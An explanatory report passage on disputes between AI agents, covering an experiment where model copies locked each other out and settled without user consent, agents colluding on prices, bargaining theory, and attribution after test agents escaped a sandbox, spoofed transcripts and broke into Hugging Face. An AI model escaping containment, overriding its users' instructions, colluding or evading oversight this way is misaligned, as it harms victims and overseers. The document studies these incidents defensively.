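Suppose the supplier's agent raises its price by 4 percent whenever the manufacturer's agent asks for earlier delivery. The manufacturer's agent has instructions to avoid future price increases, so it asks for earlier delivery whenever the price rises. The price goes from $10,000 to $10,400, then to $10,816 and then to about $11,249, at which point the price trigger causes a pause. Without the pause, the price would have reached about $14,800 after ten rounds.

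The outside price matters here, as it would have for the two Amazon booksellers. If the rule had compared each offer with the previous one, every increase would have been only 4 percent, and the trigger would never have gone off.

Because the agents don't share a clock, an acceptance should count only once the other agent has confirmed it. If an acceptance and a pause message cross in transit, the agent that receives the acceptance doesn't confirm it, and there is no deal. Restarting also requires a message from each side, so it doesn't matter if one company's clock shows that 15 minutes have passed and the other's shows 14.

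The rule could produce its own magnet effect. At $10,900, the manufacturer's agent might hurry to accept before the next increase stops the negotiation. The companies could require a five-minute wait before confirming any price within 2 percent of the limit, like the warning period for stocks. A supplier might also use its two free pauses to look for a better buyer. Moving the deadlines makes this less useful but doesn't prevent it.

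The companies can choose better limits by testing the rule on records of past negotiations. If the rule would have paused 30 out of 100 ordinary purchases, the limits are probably too tight. If the supplier won't agree to any rule, the manufacturer can still have its own agent stop at $11,000 and ask a person what to do.

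## How agents can settle a conflict themselves

A pause limits the damage, but somebody still has to decide who gets the server or the contract. Agents can sometimes settle this themselves, faster than their deployers could. In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, one model ended almost every dispute with a truce, though in some truces agents gave up what their users had asked for.

### The software-migration experiment

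In each run, Anthropic told three copies of one model to convert the same Python program, each to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). Each copy worked from its own machine, but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could control, so they could not all succeed. At first, none knew about the others. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they fought back. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the shared machine and disguised their own software to protect it from removal. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

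- Force: one agent took away the others' access.
- Passivity: all but one of the agents gave up.
- Truce: all the agents agreed on a solution, such as a stand-down.
- Not settled: the conflict was still going on when time ran out.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 percent of its runs. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled. Anthropic says this happened because the older models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to achieve.

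The agents had no built-in way to talk to each other, so those that made peace often did it through text files and notes attached to code changes. They explained that their instructions conflicted, apologized, removed their hostile software and asked for a person to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote, "My peers have behaved with integrity," and admitted that it had behaved badly itself.

The 98 percent figure counts only how runs ended, so it makes Mythos 5 look less aggressive than it was. In some runs, one agent locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better and can resort to force sooner. If the agents belonged to different companies, a lockout could start a legal dispute even if they later agreed to a truce.

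*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog commentary on the experiment, adds that the researchers deliberately chose incompatible tasks and gave every agent administrator rights. These conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use, so the figure can't predict how often real disputes will end well.

For rival companies, the biggest limitation is that all three agents were copies of one model. Copies tend to find the same proposals fair, so an offer from one is likely to appeal to the others. Similarity can also hurt them. In another Anthropic experiment, agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. A mixed group might do much worse than three copies of Mythos 5. If one agent stops fighting to write an apology and its opponent behaves like Opus 4.6, the opponent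 may use the time to lock it out.

### Who authorized the settlement

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament in which they compared how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept the codebase. In one run, the Rust agent thought Rust would probably win. In its private reasoning, it described the proposal as self-serving but principled, and warned itself not to look as if it were choosing the measure to suit itself. Rust won, and the Go and TypeScript agents abandoned their users' instructions.

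No user had agreed to this. Performance may also have been the wrong test. A company might choose TypeScript because its staff can maintain it, and a faster program in Rust would be of little use to them. The blog commentary calls the result a successful truce and a failed delegation. It recommends setting rules that the agents cannot renegotiate for who may change a goal, who may stop the work and who judges whether it is finished.

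An unauthorized settlement may not last, either. If the TypeScript user comes back the next morning and finds a program in Rust, they will probably order the migration again, and the conflict will resume. So the winning side also has a reason to ask whether the other agents were allowed to concede.

Lawyers can negotiate for a client, but they normally need the client's consent to accept a settlement. Similarly, a deployer could let its agent take steps that are easy to reverse, such as pausing, undoing its own changes, explaining its task or taking turns for an afternoon. The agent would need approval to abandon its task, make a payment or promise anything about future dealings. Under this rule, the three agents could still have run their tournament, but they would have sent the results to their users and kept the Python version running until the users decided.

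Agents should not be allowed to make some agreements, even if both deployers would like them. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same costs and instructions to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Competitors that let their agents settle disputes directly should therefore keep a record of every message and forbid the agents from discussing what their companies charge customers.

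### Why a cheaper fight can leave both sides worse off

An agent with authority to settle still has to decide how hard to bargain. Suppose agents A and B, from different companies, both need a shared server this afternoon. Each can yield, by accepting half the capacity, or press, by trying to take most of it. If both press, the server overloads and both lose data. The table gives each agent's payoff in thousands of dollars, with A's first.

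| | B yields | B presses |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A presses | 3, 1 | −5, −5 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. Each agent does best to yield if the other will press, and to press if the other will yield. So there are two stable outcomes, one better for A and the other for B, and the agents may have no way of knowing which to expect.

In another stable outcome, both agents choose at random. Let p be the probability that B presses. Yielding then earns A an average of 2(1 − p) + 1p, or 2 − p. Pressing earns 3(1 − p) − 5p, or 3 − 8p. These are equal when p = 1/7, so A then has no reason to prefer either. The same is true for B. Each agent therefore presses one time in seven and earns an average of 2 − 1/7, or about 1.857. Both press, and so fight, in one case out of 49.

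Suppose the server's operator backs up both jobs to help, so that a fight wastes the afternoon but destroys nothing. Each side now gets 0 from a fight instead of −5. Pressing earns 3 − 3p, which equals 2 − p at p = 1/2. The agents press half the time, fight in a quarter of cases and expect only 1.5 each. The backup makes both companies worse off because the danger of losing data had discouraged their agents from pressing.

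This doesn't always happen. If a custom such as first come, first served tells both agents who should yield, they don't fight, however much or little damage a fight would do. Making fights more destructive to discourage them is a bad idea, since agents that misread each other will sometimes fight anyway. But people who design backups, refunds or insurance for agents should expect some agents to take more risks as a result. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, raises the same concern about its own proposals, because agents may demand more if they expect a conflict to do less harm.

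### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposed a way to make fights less harmful without making them more frequent. In the server case, the operator would back up both jobs, but the companies would instruct their agents to choose as if a fight still gave each side −5. Each agent would still press one time in seven, so both would press in one case out of 49, and each side would then get 0 instead of −5. The other outcomes would not change, so each side's expected value would rise by 5/49, to 1.959.

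| | Each agent presses | They fight | Each side expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fight costs 5 | 1 time in 7 | 2% of the time | 1.857 |
| A fight costs 0, and the agents act on that | 1 time in 2 | 25% of the time | 1.5 |
| A fight costs 0, but the agents choose as if it cost 5 | 1 time in 7 | 2% of the time | 1.959 |

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this kind of improvement *safe* because it leaves neither side worse off, however the agents would have played. If A's agent would always have pressed and B's would always have yielded without the arrangement, they still do so with it, and neither company loses anything.

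If the companies can agree that both agents will yield, which would earn them 2 each, they should. But *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that each side may expect to press while the other yields. A company that expects 3 won't accept 2, and a company that doesn't expect 3 may claim that it does to get a better deal. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the companies to agree on what would otherwise have happened, or on what would be fair.

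In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries want to annex a desert with oil. If both send armies, they fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each. The governments could instead tell their negotiators to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash of demands as if it were a war. The negotiators would then be as careful as before, but a clash would do no harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a historical precedent, single combat, in which two champions fight and their armies accept the result.

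The theory assumes that agents never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does. It also assumes that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is questionable for language models, which may become bolder when they read that a fight is harmless.

### Promises the other side can check

Each company has a strong reason to cheat. Suppose B's agent keeps its promise and presses one time in seven, while A secretly tells its agent to press every time. A's expected value then rises from 1.959 to 2.571 (3 × 6/7), and B's falls to 0.857.

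Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore assume that the instructions are binding and visible to both companies, and that each company's instruction applies only if the other gives a matching one. Signed identities would let each company confirm who made a promise, but not whether the agent will follow it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, observe that to prove an agent is pursuing an altered goal, a company would need to show others in detail how the agent makes decisions. Few companies would show a competitor that much.

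Sauerberg and Oesterheld's alternative is a *token game*, which relies on promises that others can check afterward. Each agent announces a move, but the announcement has no effect by itself. The companies have agreed beforehand what they will do after each combination of announcements. If one company breaks this agreement, the other can see it and go to court or warn future partners.

A simple token game would not help with the server. If the companies promised that two announcements of "press" would lead to a harmless result, they would be back to the cheap fight, and their agents would press half the time. In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this problem by bringing in an outside investor. For the server, the scheme would work as follows:

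1. Sale: Before the agents choose, an investor pays the companies for the right to collect 14 if both agents announce "press." This happens one time in 49, so the right is worth 14/49, or 0.286. The companies split the money.
2. Announcement: Each agent announces "press" or "yield."
3. Sharing: Whatever the agents announce, the companies share the server, which is worth 2 to each.
4. Payment: The companies then pay the difference between this and the result the agents announced. If only A's agent pressed, B pays A 1, which leaves them with 3 and 1. If both pressed, each company pays the investor 7 and ends up at −5.

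Each company expects 1.857 plus its 0.143 from the sale, or exactly 2. Nobody loses data or has to inspect an agent's reasoning, because each company really does lose 5 in a clash.

The scheme has demanding conditions. The companies must be able to make the payments, and they can't make earlier promises that drive up the investor's price. The investor must have no influence over the agents, since it profits when they clash. The companies also shouldn't learn the price until afterward, because they could infer from it how likely the investor thinks a clash is. If the table's values are in thousands of dollars, the right would sell for about $286, less than the cost of writing the contract. The scheme is more realistic for large disputes or for thousands of small ones covered by one contract.

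Promises can also fail because of timing. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems that each commit to demanding 60 percent of a resource before either can see that the other has done the same. If each instead promised to back down when the other had already committed, the other could exploit this by committing to a high demand.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) develops a partial solution called *renegotiation*. Each agent makes the demand it would have made without renegotiation. If the demands clash and both agents have a renegotiation clause, each proposes a less harmful outcome. If the proposals match, the agents accept that outcome. For example, two agents that each demand 60 percent of the server might agree to wait until the evening instead of overloading it.

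The agents could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on randomly generated games, 50,000 at each of seven sizes, allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements more common and more valuable. But payments also generally made it harder for the players to agree on an improvement, because they could now argue about how to divide the gains.

### Deflecting threats with surrogate goals

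A company could also reduce the harm from threats by giving its agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that exists only to attract threats. Suppose a competitor's agent tells the company's agent to leave a local market, or the competitor will spend $100 on ads attacking the company. The company's agent might have the surrogate goal of preventing the competitor from burning $100, and care about this as much as about preventing the ads. The competitor can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs it the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the competitor carries out that threat, the company loses nothing.

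According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the name in a 2017 blog post. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow surrogate goals. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money, and checked whether a model gave in to both equally often.

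Simply explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt worked poorly. Training the model on examples worked much better, as did splitting the task into three separate requests. In the first, the model was asked whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. In the second, it was asked to rewrite that threat as an ordinary one, and in the third, to respond to the rewritten version. The third request therefore gave no indication that the original threat was harmless.

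The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning for some other reason, such as a fire, the method changed the models' behavior by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 points for training. But it often failed with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite many of the threats.

These results are only a first step. The models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now very old, and they could only give in or refuse. A real agent could also make a counteroffer or call the police, and it is less clear what the equivalent responses to a harmless threat would be. The competitor also has to believe that the agent cares about the burned money, which brings back the problem of proving an altered goal. Since both threats work equally well, the competitor may still choose the harmful one. The company could discourage this by making its agent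 slightly less willing to give in to threats of real harm.

### Negotiation, mediation and fixed rules

Most disputes between agents are about dividing something, and simpler methods may be enough to settle them. *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) compares three such methods on a simulated power grid. Two agents shared control of diesel generators and batteries. One tried to keep costs low, and the other tried to keep energy in reserve.

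The researchers chose an hour when grid electricity was expensive. The cost agent wanted to run the generators at full power and discharge the batteries. The reserve agent wanted to save the diesel and charge the batteries. The agents tried to reach agreement in three ways:

- Direct negotiation: The agents exchanged offers and counteroffers.
- Mediation: A third agent collected their proposals and suggested compromises.
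- Fixed procedure: A formula calculated each compromise, and the agents responded with new proposals. If they did not agree within ten rounds, the last compromise became the result.

The formula gives more weight to an agent that has moved closer to the compromise. Suppose one agent wants a setting of 0 and the other wants 10, so the first compromise is 5. The first agent then moves to 3, but the second moves only to 9. A plain average of the new proposals would be 6, which would reward the second agent for conceding less. The formula instead weights each agent by its original distance from the compromise divided by its current distance. The first agent gets a weight of 5/2 and the second gets 5/4, so the compromise stays at 5.

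Poudel and colleagues ran each method 20 times. In the table, 1 is the best possible result for an agent and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Reserve agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

All three methods did better on average than splitting the difference, because the agents had different priorities. The cost agent could give up diesel without losing much in return for using the batteries. Direct negotiation produced the most efficient results, meaning that neither agent could have done better without the other doing worse. But its results varied widely from run to run and often favored one side. Poudel and colleagues found that more structure made the results more consistent and fairer, but less efficient.

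The averages don't show this gain in fairness. The average gap between the two agents was 0.12 with the mediator and 0.07 with either of the other methods. Poudel and colleagues judged fairness from individual runs, and an average can hide runs that strongly favored one agent if others favored its opponent. Individual runs matter to companies whose agents meet only once, since they may never get a chance to make up for an unfair result. Companies whose agents meet every day could reasonably prefer direct negotiation.

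The study also made agreement easier than it would be between rivals. Both agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a software tool helped them calculate concessions toward a compromise. In the mediated version, the cost agent's instructions warned that it would "not be considered in the future" if there was no agreement within ten rounds. A competitor's agent might have no such reason to compromise and could lie about what it wanted.

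Agents can use a mediator without revealing their full goals to each other, which is useful when those goals are trade secrets. But whoever runs the mediator may favor one side. A cloud provider mediating between two customers, for example, may favor the larger one. To reduce this risk, the companies could choose the mediator together before any dispute and let either side reject its proposals. A fixed procedure requires less trust than a mediator because both companies can check the calculation themselves.

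Whatever method the companies choose, they need to decide what happens if the agents fail to agree. In one run of the fixed procedure, the reserve agent conceded less and less, and after ten rounds it still refused to let the batteries discharge. The formula's last compromise then decided the outcome. Without such a fallback, the agents could have argued until the hour was over. For the shared server, the fallback could be to take turns of an hour each. It should not let the agent holding the server keep it, because that agent could then win by refusing every offer.

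## Finding out whose agent it was and whether harm was meant

After an intrusion, the other agent has often gone, so the affected organization's agents can't negotiate with it. The organization then has to work out from traces whom to contact and how worried to be. For a time in July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face were both investigating the same intrusion without knowing it was the same one.

### Four questions

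Attribution combines four questions, and the answer to one may reveal little about the others:

- Which agent acted? The deployer needs to know this to stop the right one.
- Which model did it run on? Other agents on that model may do the same thing.
- Which deployer ran it? This is the organization to contact.
- What did the deployer intend? The affected organization's response depends mostly on this.

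The model an agent runs on is weak evidence of who deployed it, because anyone can rent a commercial model, and anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model, which is free to download. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the July intrusion. An outsider who found traces of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's servers and blamed a Chinese attacker would have mistaken the investigators for the intruder. The security expert Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, thinks the intrusion would have become an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out.

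### Two investigations of one intrusion

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym when some of the agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold material about the test. From July 11 to 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

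| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into its systems | Does not notice |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion, with the operator and model unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about its own systems, stops the tests and sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Replies that it has already replaced two of the credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials and reports them |
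| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

(Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the customer enquiry under July 16, but OpenAI's later report gives July 17.)

Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the July 19 alert. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept files, and saved its contents. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder in its systems had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its investigation had turned up the same outside account and the hostname, or network name, of a server that OpenAI ran.

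None of these clues would have been conclusive alone. The agents had begun with Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, including 14 in one public dataset, and anyone else could have found those too. OpenAI concluded from the matching credentials only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Others could also have used the outside account, because its credentials had leaked as well. The hostname pointed to OpenAI, but an attacker can plant a name to mislead investigators. It would have been much harder to fake all three clues in two companies' separate records.

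OpenAI (2026) wrote in its July 21 announcement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but the link to Hugging Face became known only through Hugging Face's reply.

### What each company was missing

Hugging Face could see what the intruder had done on its platform. It also retrieved some of the agents' logs from a third party's machine, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. From these it reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes. But it had to infer the agents' purpose, and concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR, which later read the agents' reasoning, found that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had that reasoning all along but didn't know what the agents had done to Hugging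 Face.

A company can't count on getting logs from somebody else's machine. It will usually have to ask the machine's owner or host to save them, and it should do so on the first day, since temporary machines may disappear within hours.

The two companies' first public accounts also differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Both accounts described parts of the same attack, since the agents had used exposed credentials to upload the dataset. Investigators should expect honest accounts to disagree at first, and compare the underlying records before concluding that one side is lying.

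The agents attacked from a machine that belonged to a bystander, a customer of the cloud company Modal. Anyone who traced the attack only one step back would have blamed that customer, and if Hugging Face had retaliated against the source, it would have harmed someone who had done nothing to it. Even Hugging Face's published reconstruction needed a correction about third parties. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on July 30 Hugging Face clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's test and that an unknown party had set up the software on the machine.

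Hugging Face also had trouble analyzing its own evidence. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first sent its logs to leading commercial models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

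It recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident. Using one also keeps stolen credentials in the logs from reaching anyone else. This matters more between rivals, because the provider of a commercial model could turn out to have deployed the intruding agent. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that places fewer restrictions on defenders, but only after the two companies had identified the intruder. A company that wants such access should apply before an emergency.

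### Which agents and which models

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent coordinated many of the others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Stopping only the agents that appeared in Hugging Face's logs might therefore have left the coordinating agent running.

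The agents also chose their own names. METR's investigators at first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was part of an agent's name. Logins were not much help either. OpenAI had long given many agents the same login for an internal software library, so a log would show that some agent had connected, but not which one. A separate login for each run would have avoided this problem.

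OpenAI traced the attack to two models. An experimental model that it used only for research carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, carried out the rest. Once OpenAI knew which models were involved, it knew what else to shut down. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on models in the research model's family, but they later found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

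Investigators should be careful about using a shared tool to identify an agent. If the same key or program turns up in two places, the second agent may only have found what the first one left. On July 19, for example, agents running on a third OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left, and used them to regain access to one of OpenAI's own systems.

### Records to keep

OpenAI could make the match because its staff had saved the files from the outside account before removing them. Both companies also rebuilt the machines that the agents had broken into. Rebuilding is sensible, but it erases evidence unless someone copies the disks first. The next table lists suggestions for what each side should save.

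| Question | Deployer | Affected organization |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent? | Run number, transcript, logins issued to the run | Time of each action, account and network address used |
| Which model? | Exact version, settings, safeguards turned off | The intruder's commands and files (weak evidence) |
| Which deployer? | Outgoing network traffic, outside accounts the agent used | Hostnames, outside accounts, list of stolen credentials |
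| What intent? | Prompt, reward, permissions, alerts, staff decisions | What the agent opened, copied, changed and left alone |

Staff decisions are easy to overlook because machine logs don't record them. On June 27, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. The staff on duty traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. What they knew at the time is important for judging how careless OpenAI was. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

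Transcripts need a second copy that agents cannot access. METR found spoofed passages in some transcripts, but OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Outsiders would struggle to settle such a disagreement without an independent copy.

Companies should also record times in one time zone and keep the records for at least a year. In August, after disclosing three test intrusions, Anthropic found a fourth that dated from January. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days would no longer have had the records from January.

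### Comparing stolen credentials without revealing them

Hugging Face had a list of stolen credentials by the time it published its disclosure, and OpenAI's agents had been passing some of Hugging Face's credentials around since July 10. Comparing the two sets on July 16 might have revealed the link four days earlier, but a victim can't simply send its stolen passwords to every AI company to check for a match.

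It could send fingerprints instead. This is a suggestion, not an established practice between AI companies, but the mathematics is standard. A *hash function* turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same credential always produces the same code, and there is no practical way to calculate the credential from the code. The comparison could work like this:

1. Replacement: The victim replaces the stolen credentials so that the old ones no longer work.
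2. Fingerprints: It hashes the old credentials and sends the codes to companies that run many agents.
3. Search: Each company hashes the credentials in its agents' transcripts and files and looks for a match.
4. Proof: A company with a match calls the victim, which sends it a random word. The company adds the word to the credential, hashes the two together and returns the result. Someone who has seen only the list of codes can't do this, so the victim can screen out hoaxes.

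The method is safe only for credentials that nobody can guess. A random key of 32 letters and digits has about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible values, but a password of eight lowercase letters has only 209 billion. A computer that tests ten billion per second would find the password from its code within 21 seconds. The victim should leave such passwords off the list, particularly if people may have reused them elsewhere.

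The deployer, too, may not want to reveal whose credentials its agents have collected. OpenAI's agents, for example, had used credentials for several other services. A method called *private set intersection* lets two companies learn which entries their lists share without showing each other the rest.

Suppose both companies have the same credential and its code is 5. Each picks a secret power, raises 5 to that power, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. The victim picks 3 and gets 10 (5³ is 125). The deployer picks 4 and gets 4 (5⁴ is 625). They exchange results, and each raises the other's to its own secret power. The victim calculates 4³, or 64, and the deployer calculates 10⁴, or 10,000. Both leave a remainder of 18, so the companies know they started with the same credential. Real systems use far larger numbers, so neither side can work backward to the other's entries.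 The companies should also limit the length of the lists, because either could pad its own with guesses.

Neither method catches a deployer that lies, since one that ordered the intrusion can report that it found no match. The comparison helps honest deployers that don't yet know what their agents have done, which was OpenAI's position from July 13 to July 20.

### When the deployer is known but the permission is disputed

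Anthropic faced almost the opposite problem in October 2026, when the deployer came forward on its own. Cathedral, a startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents went through other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems.

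Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty program, a standing offer to outsiders who find and report security flaws. The companies disagree about whether it followed the program's terms. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese-language account based on the Washington Post's reporting, gives both positions. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of breaking some of the rules, not fully disclosing what it did inside the systems, and exaggerating what its findings mean for national security. Cathedral replies that it followed good research practice and accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

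Alex Stamos, a security executive who read Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation, thinks the researchers found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better. He may well be right, but the existence of a real flaw does not show that Cathedral had permission to exploit it.

The agents are known to be Cathedral's, and it is undisputed that Cathedral meant to get in. The evidence that matters is the bounty rules as they stood that day and a complete record of what the agents did. Anthropic could compare its logs with the agents' transcripts. If the agents opened 40 salary records and Cathedral's report mentioned five, the disclosure was incomplete. If the numbers matched, Anthropic's accusation would look much weaker.

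A company can also give permission only for systems it controls, and the software Cathedral went through belonged to other firms. Cathedral's researchers changed course after spending several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, and that change would have been a good time to ask whether the new route was allowed. Bounty programs could prevent some of these disputes by stating whether testers may use autonomous agents, whether outside suppliers' software is included, and which logs testers must hand over.

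### Accident or excuse

An affected organization can mistake an accident for an attack, or it can believe a company that says its agent broke in by mistake when the company wanted the break-in to happen.

Hugging Face avoided the first mistake. In its disclosure, it accused nobody and said it did not know which model the intruder had used. If it had publicly accused the wrong company, that company might have cut off contact or retaliated, and OpenAI's staff might have called their lawyers before they called Hugging Face. Hugging Face did contact the FBI before OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports, but a company can report a break-in without knowing who did it or why.

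The second mistake could become more tempting as accidents become more common. Suppose a company gives its agent hacking tools and tells it to "find out everything you can about our competitor's prices." If the agent breaks into the competitor's database, the company can apologize, point to the harmless wording of its prompt and keep what it has learned, even though it chose not to prevent the break-in.

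After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told reporters, "We strongly believe there was no malicious intent." The evidence mostly supports this, though some of it is much stronger than the rest.

The best evidence that OpenAI did not intend the attack on Hugging Face is that the agents also attacked OpenAI. They read 956 of its stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A company that planned to steal from a competitor would be unlikely to let the same agents attack its own systems. The agents' choice of targets is also consistent with an accident. The only customer content they accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets that seemed related to hacking benchmarks, although they also took source code and many credentials.

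Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agents made every destructive request to the company's cloud services as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This suggests that the agents weren't trying to break anything, but it is weak evidence about what their deployer wanted, because a spy who wanted to stay unnoticed would be just as careful.

OpenAI also let outsiders check part of its account. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. They found that agents had joined the attack while recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information. METR writes that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions,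 except where its report notes otherwise. The review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or confirm the claims in OpenAI's technical report. It is therefore good evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but much weaker evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew.

A deployer can be at fault without intending harm. In late May, before the June 27 alert, an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and getting forbidden internet access. On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI seems to have been careless after repeated warnings, which differs from both an attack and an unforeseeable accident. Schneier has asked why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. He compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that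 also spread out of its creator's control.

An affected organization should give the most weight to evidence that a dishonest deployer would find hard to fake:

- Instructions: The prompt, reward and permissions, from a copy made before the incident that the deployer could not have edited since.
- Use of the data: Records of who opened the stolen files afterward. If a competitor's price list went from the agent's folder to the sales department, the company has lost its excuse.
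- Timing of the admission: A deployer that reports an intrusion nobody else has noticed is more believable than one that admits to it after the victim has found its server's name. OpenAI was somewhere in between, because Hugging Face had the hostname but had not publicly accused anyone.
- History: A second accident of the same kind, after the deployer promised to fix the first, deserves much less trust.

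Suppose deployers describe 100 intrusions as accidents, but 10 were deliberate. The claim does not help identify those 10, because all 100 deployers make it. Now suppose an independent reviewer asks for records, and 80 percent of the honest deployers can produce convincing records, while 10 percent of the dishonest deployers can fake them.

| | Honest | Dishonest | Share that are dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
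| Convincing records | 72 | 1 | 1.4% |
| No convincing records | 18 | 9 | 33% |

With these numbers, good records almost clear a deployer. Missing records raise the suspicion from 10 to 33 percent, but two-thirds of the deployers without them are still honest and probably just kept poor logs. A victim that retaliated against every deployer without good records would be wrong twice as often as it was right.

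Even before the victim knows whether harm was meant, it can block the agent, replace its own credentials, and ask the deployer to save its records, return or delete the data, and show who has seen it. An honest deployer has little reason to refuse, and these steps would take away much of what a dishonest one hoped to gain.

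## Contacting the other company, reporting the incident and settling the damage

A deployer that finds its agent in another company's systems should contact that company the same day, even if it can't yet explain what happened. The other company may not have noticed, and its stolen credentials will keep working until it replaces them. Reports to regulators can usually wait a few days, and settling who pays may take months.

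### The first message

The first message should describe what the sender saw and when, give identifiers the other side can search for, and list what the sender has stopped. It should also make clear what the sender wants the other side to do and what the sender doesn't know yet. A deployer might write:

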